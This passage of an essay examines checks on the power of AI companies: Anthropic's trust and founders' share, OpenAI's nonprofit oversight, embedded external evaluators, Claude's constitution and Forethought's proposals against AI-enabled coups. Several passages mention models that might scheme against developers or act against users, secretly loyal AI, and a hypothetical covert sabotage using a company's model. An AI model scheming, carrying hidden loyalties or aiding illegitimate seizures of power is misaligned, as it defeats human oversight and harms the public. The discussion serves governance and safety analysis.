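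The trust can also be changed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company expected most changes to have the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough majority of stockholders could act without it. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement described this stockholder power as a check on the trustees. Fortune (2026) called it a kill switch. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

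If he is right, the people whom the trust restrains could set it aside as long as they agreed with one another. Anthropic's employees would be able to vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to quit before they could undo their board's decision in 2023. Requiring the employees' agreement is still better than letting the founders act alone, because thousands of people would have to hear the reasons, though all of them would have a stake in the company's growth.

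In early October, the trust's founding agreement and a related voting agreement were still secret. loops thought Anthropic should publish both, because its stated purpose is to benefit humanity and people can't assess a safeguard without knowing how it can be switched off. Publishing them would not have slowed Anthropic's research.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also disclosed a single founders' share. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. It earns no money, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, so the founders' company can outvote them on those matters even if they all agree.

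A majority of the founders decides how to cast the founders' votes. If they can't agree, those votes follow the split among the ordinary shares. The founders' share has no fixed end date, but it lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could cast just over half the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

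Each Anthropic founder has promised to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company together. After the gifts they would together own about 2%, but their voting power would stay the same. The pledge limits their wealth but not their control, which should matter more to someone worried about concentrated power.

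The founders' share mainly restrains investors, who cannot force Anthropic to abandon an expensive safeguard by voting out the directors. This is a benefit, since investor pressure helped defeat OpenAI's board. The share does not restrain the founders. The trust restrains them to a degree, because its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but nobody who represents the general public has a vote. Anthropic therefore does reasonably well on openness, now that it has published the structure, but poorly on whether others can take the power away.

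Public officials have a small role in OpenAI's present structure. Under an agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker noted that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is only an observer on the board of the business.

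However, many of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general and asked to change the agreement, though having to ask them is still an outside check on the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

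Directors and officials can't stop something they don't know about. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

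Anthropic began to provide this in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto the reports but can require narrow redactions.

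The change in terms was large. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older rules. They saw only Anthropic's own report on its risks, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. It did neither, but readers had to take that on trust, because a company with a veto can suppress a bad review without anyone learning that it existed.

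In September, when Amodei first proposed relying on METR, Gyges objected that it was too close to Anthropic, had too few people, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. To support the first objection, he noted that financial auditors may not live with or date the people they audit. The team has six people, which supports his second objection, although six people can still find a lot if they choose what to look at.

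His third and most serious objection is that Anthropic could end the arrangement if METR published something damaging. Everyone would notice and the company would lose trust, but METR would have no further recourse. Only a law like the one that puts examiners in banks would remove this weakness.

OpenAI chose four outside groups in November, and most of them have narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that examines the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.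 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked like contract work.

Apollo's terms show how a company can limit what outsiders tell the public without censoring their conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affects the conclusions.

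That last right has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said limited access might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against their users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Mowshowitz had warned a week earlier that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, but welcomed it as more than anyone had forced OpenAI to do. An inconclusive assessment is disappointing, but it would be worse if OpenAI could advertise that Apollo had looked and found nothing.

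Evaluators of this kind make a company's use of power more transparent, but they can't take that power away. Their reports matter only if trustees, employees or governments are willing to act on them.

### Limits built into AI

In the past, people who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and clerks to carry out their orders, and some refused. An AI company or a government with very capable AI might no longer need them. One response is to train the AI to refuse such orders too.

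Anthropic tries to restrain its own power through Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should act and why. The version published in January 2026 includes a short list of things Claude must never do. One is to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether those involved are acting openly. Much the same three questions apply to advocates.

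The constitution also tells Claude to suspect manipulation or faulty reasoning if it finds itself persuaded that helping someone gain great power would be for the best. Yudkowsky gave people much the same advice in 2008.

A rule that Anthropic writes, trains into its model and can rewrite is still self-restraint. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers general-use Claude models, and the company has acknowledged that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Someone inside the company who planned to misuse AI would presumably choose a model that was less likely to object.

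Forethought, a research nonprofit where William MacAskill works, has proposed ways to close these gaps. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Someone might secretly train them to serve a particular person or group while appearing to obey the law. A few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

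They proposed a different remedy for each. Developers and governments should forbid AI from helping with coups, and no single official should be able to direct enough military AI to stage one. Outside experts should inspect models for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from tampering with training or using versions without safeguards. Companies should also share their most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, such as legislatures, courts and the executive, so that no small group has exclusive access.

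The last proposal conflicts with some plans for AI safety. A company that keeps its best model secret so that criminals and rivals can't use it also gives its own leaders exclusive access. Anthropic's limited early release of Mythos was a partial compromise, because it gave some outside organizations access. Forethought's proposals would also obstruct a pivotal act, because an AI that refuses to help its developer seize control will refuse even when the developer means well.

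### When the holder thinks that keeping a rule would be catastrophic

The hardest test for any of these rules is someone in power who sincerely believes that breaking it would save the world. Suppose a co-founder and chief executive of a company like Anthropic becomes convinced that a reckless rival is weeks away from building AI that nobody can control. She wants to use her company's best model to secretly sabotage the rival's computers. She is not greedy, and she has thought about it carefully.

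| Rule | Who or what could stop her | Does it still bind her? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and honesty | Her conscience | Only if she allows no exceptions |
| Published conditions for resigning | Colleagues who keep their word | Partly, if she needs them |
| Declining equity | Nothing, since she isn't acting for money | No |
| Spreading money and talent | Outside groups that don't depend on her | Partly, if they find out |
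| Laws that apply to every company | Courts and regulators | Yes, if they can act in time |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors who can dismiss her | Yes, if they know and nobody overrules the trust |
| Founders' share | Nothing, since it protects her from investors | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Public reports | Partly, until she ends their access |
| Claude's constitution | A model that refuses | Yes, unless she can use one that won't |
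| Forethought's safeguards | Security staff, inspectors and other institutions with similar AI | Yes, where they are in force |

An advocate who holds power is still constrained when her judgment is mistaken if the rules require cooperation from someone who may not share her beliefs. Rules that depend on her own judgment fail in that case. Secrecy weakens nearly all of these rules, so the right to know what a company is doing matters more than any right to stop it.

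She might be right about the rival, in which case a rule that stops her could contribute to a catastrophe. But the rules still allow her to show her evidence to the trustees, the evaluators, the government and the rival's own staff. If she can't convince any of them, she has some reason to doubt that the evidence is as strong as she thinks.

A good rule can also allow for emergencies, as long as someone other than the person it restrains declares them. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator to deal with a crisis, usually at the Senate's request. The consul normally chose another man, who had to step down within six months. An AI company could similarly let its trustees suspend a rule for a few weeks and require them to publish the reasons afterward. The chief executive could ask for the suspension but not grant it. Such safeguards can fail, as they did when Julius Caesar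 had himself made dictator for life.

### Does restraint hand the advantage to rivals?

Many people at AI companies object that rules will restrain only those with scruples. They argue that if a careful company stops to consult its trustees while a careless one trains its next model, the careless one will win. Mowshowitz found this reasoning in Anthropic's filing. He took the company's central business plan to be getting AI to improve itself, and reported its warning that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, although it delayed some models a month later.

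The objection is wrong about how much most of the rules would disadvantage those who follow them. A company does not fall behind by publishing its trust agreement, filling an empty board seat, letting evaluators report what they find, or training its AI to refuse to help with a coup. Advocates who disclose their funding may lose a few meetings. Competition is therefore a poor explanation for a company's resistance to such measures.

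Restraint can also make a company safer from its rivals. Competitors have less reason to rush if they can verify that the leader isn't planning to use its AI against them. An agreement to slow down requires the same kind of verification, so a company that already admits evaluators and accepts binding limits will find it easier to reach one. It can also ask for a strict law without seeming to want to restrain only others.

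The objection is serious for rules that slow a company down, especially a promise to pause alone, because a long pause by one company might leave less careful developers in front. The best reply is to make the rule depend on something an outside body can confirm, such as a regulator's finding that rivals have accepted the same limit. The company should not decide for itself whether its rivals are bad enough to excuse it, because every developer in the race already believes that about some rival, and a rule with that exception would bind none of them.
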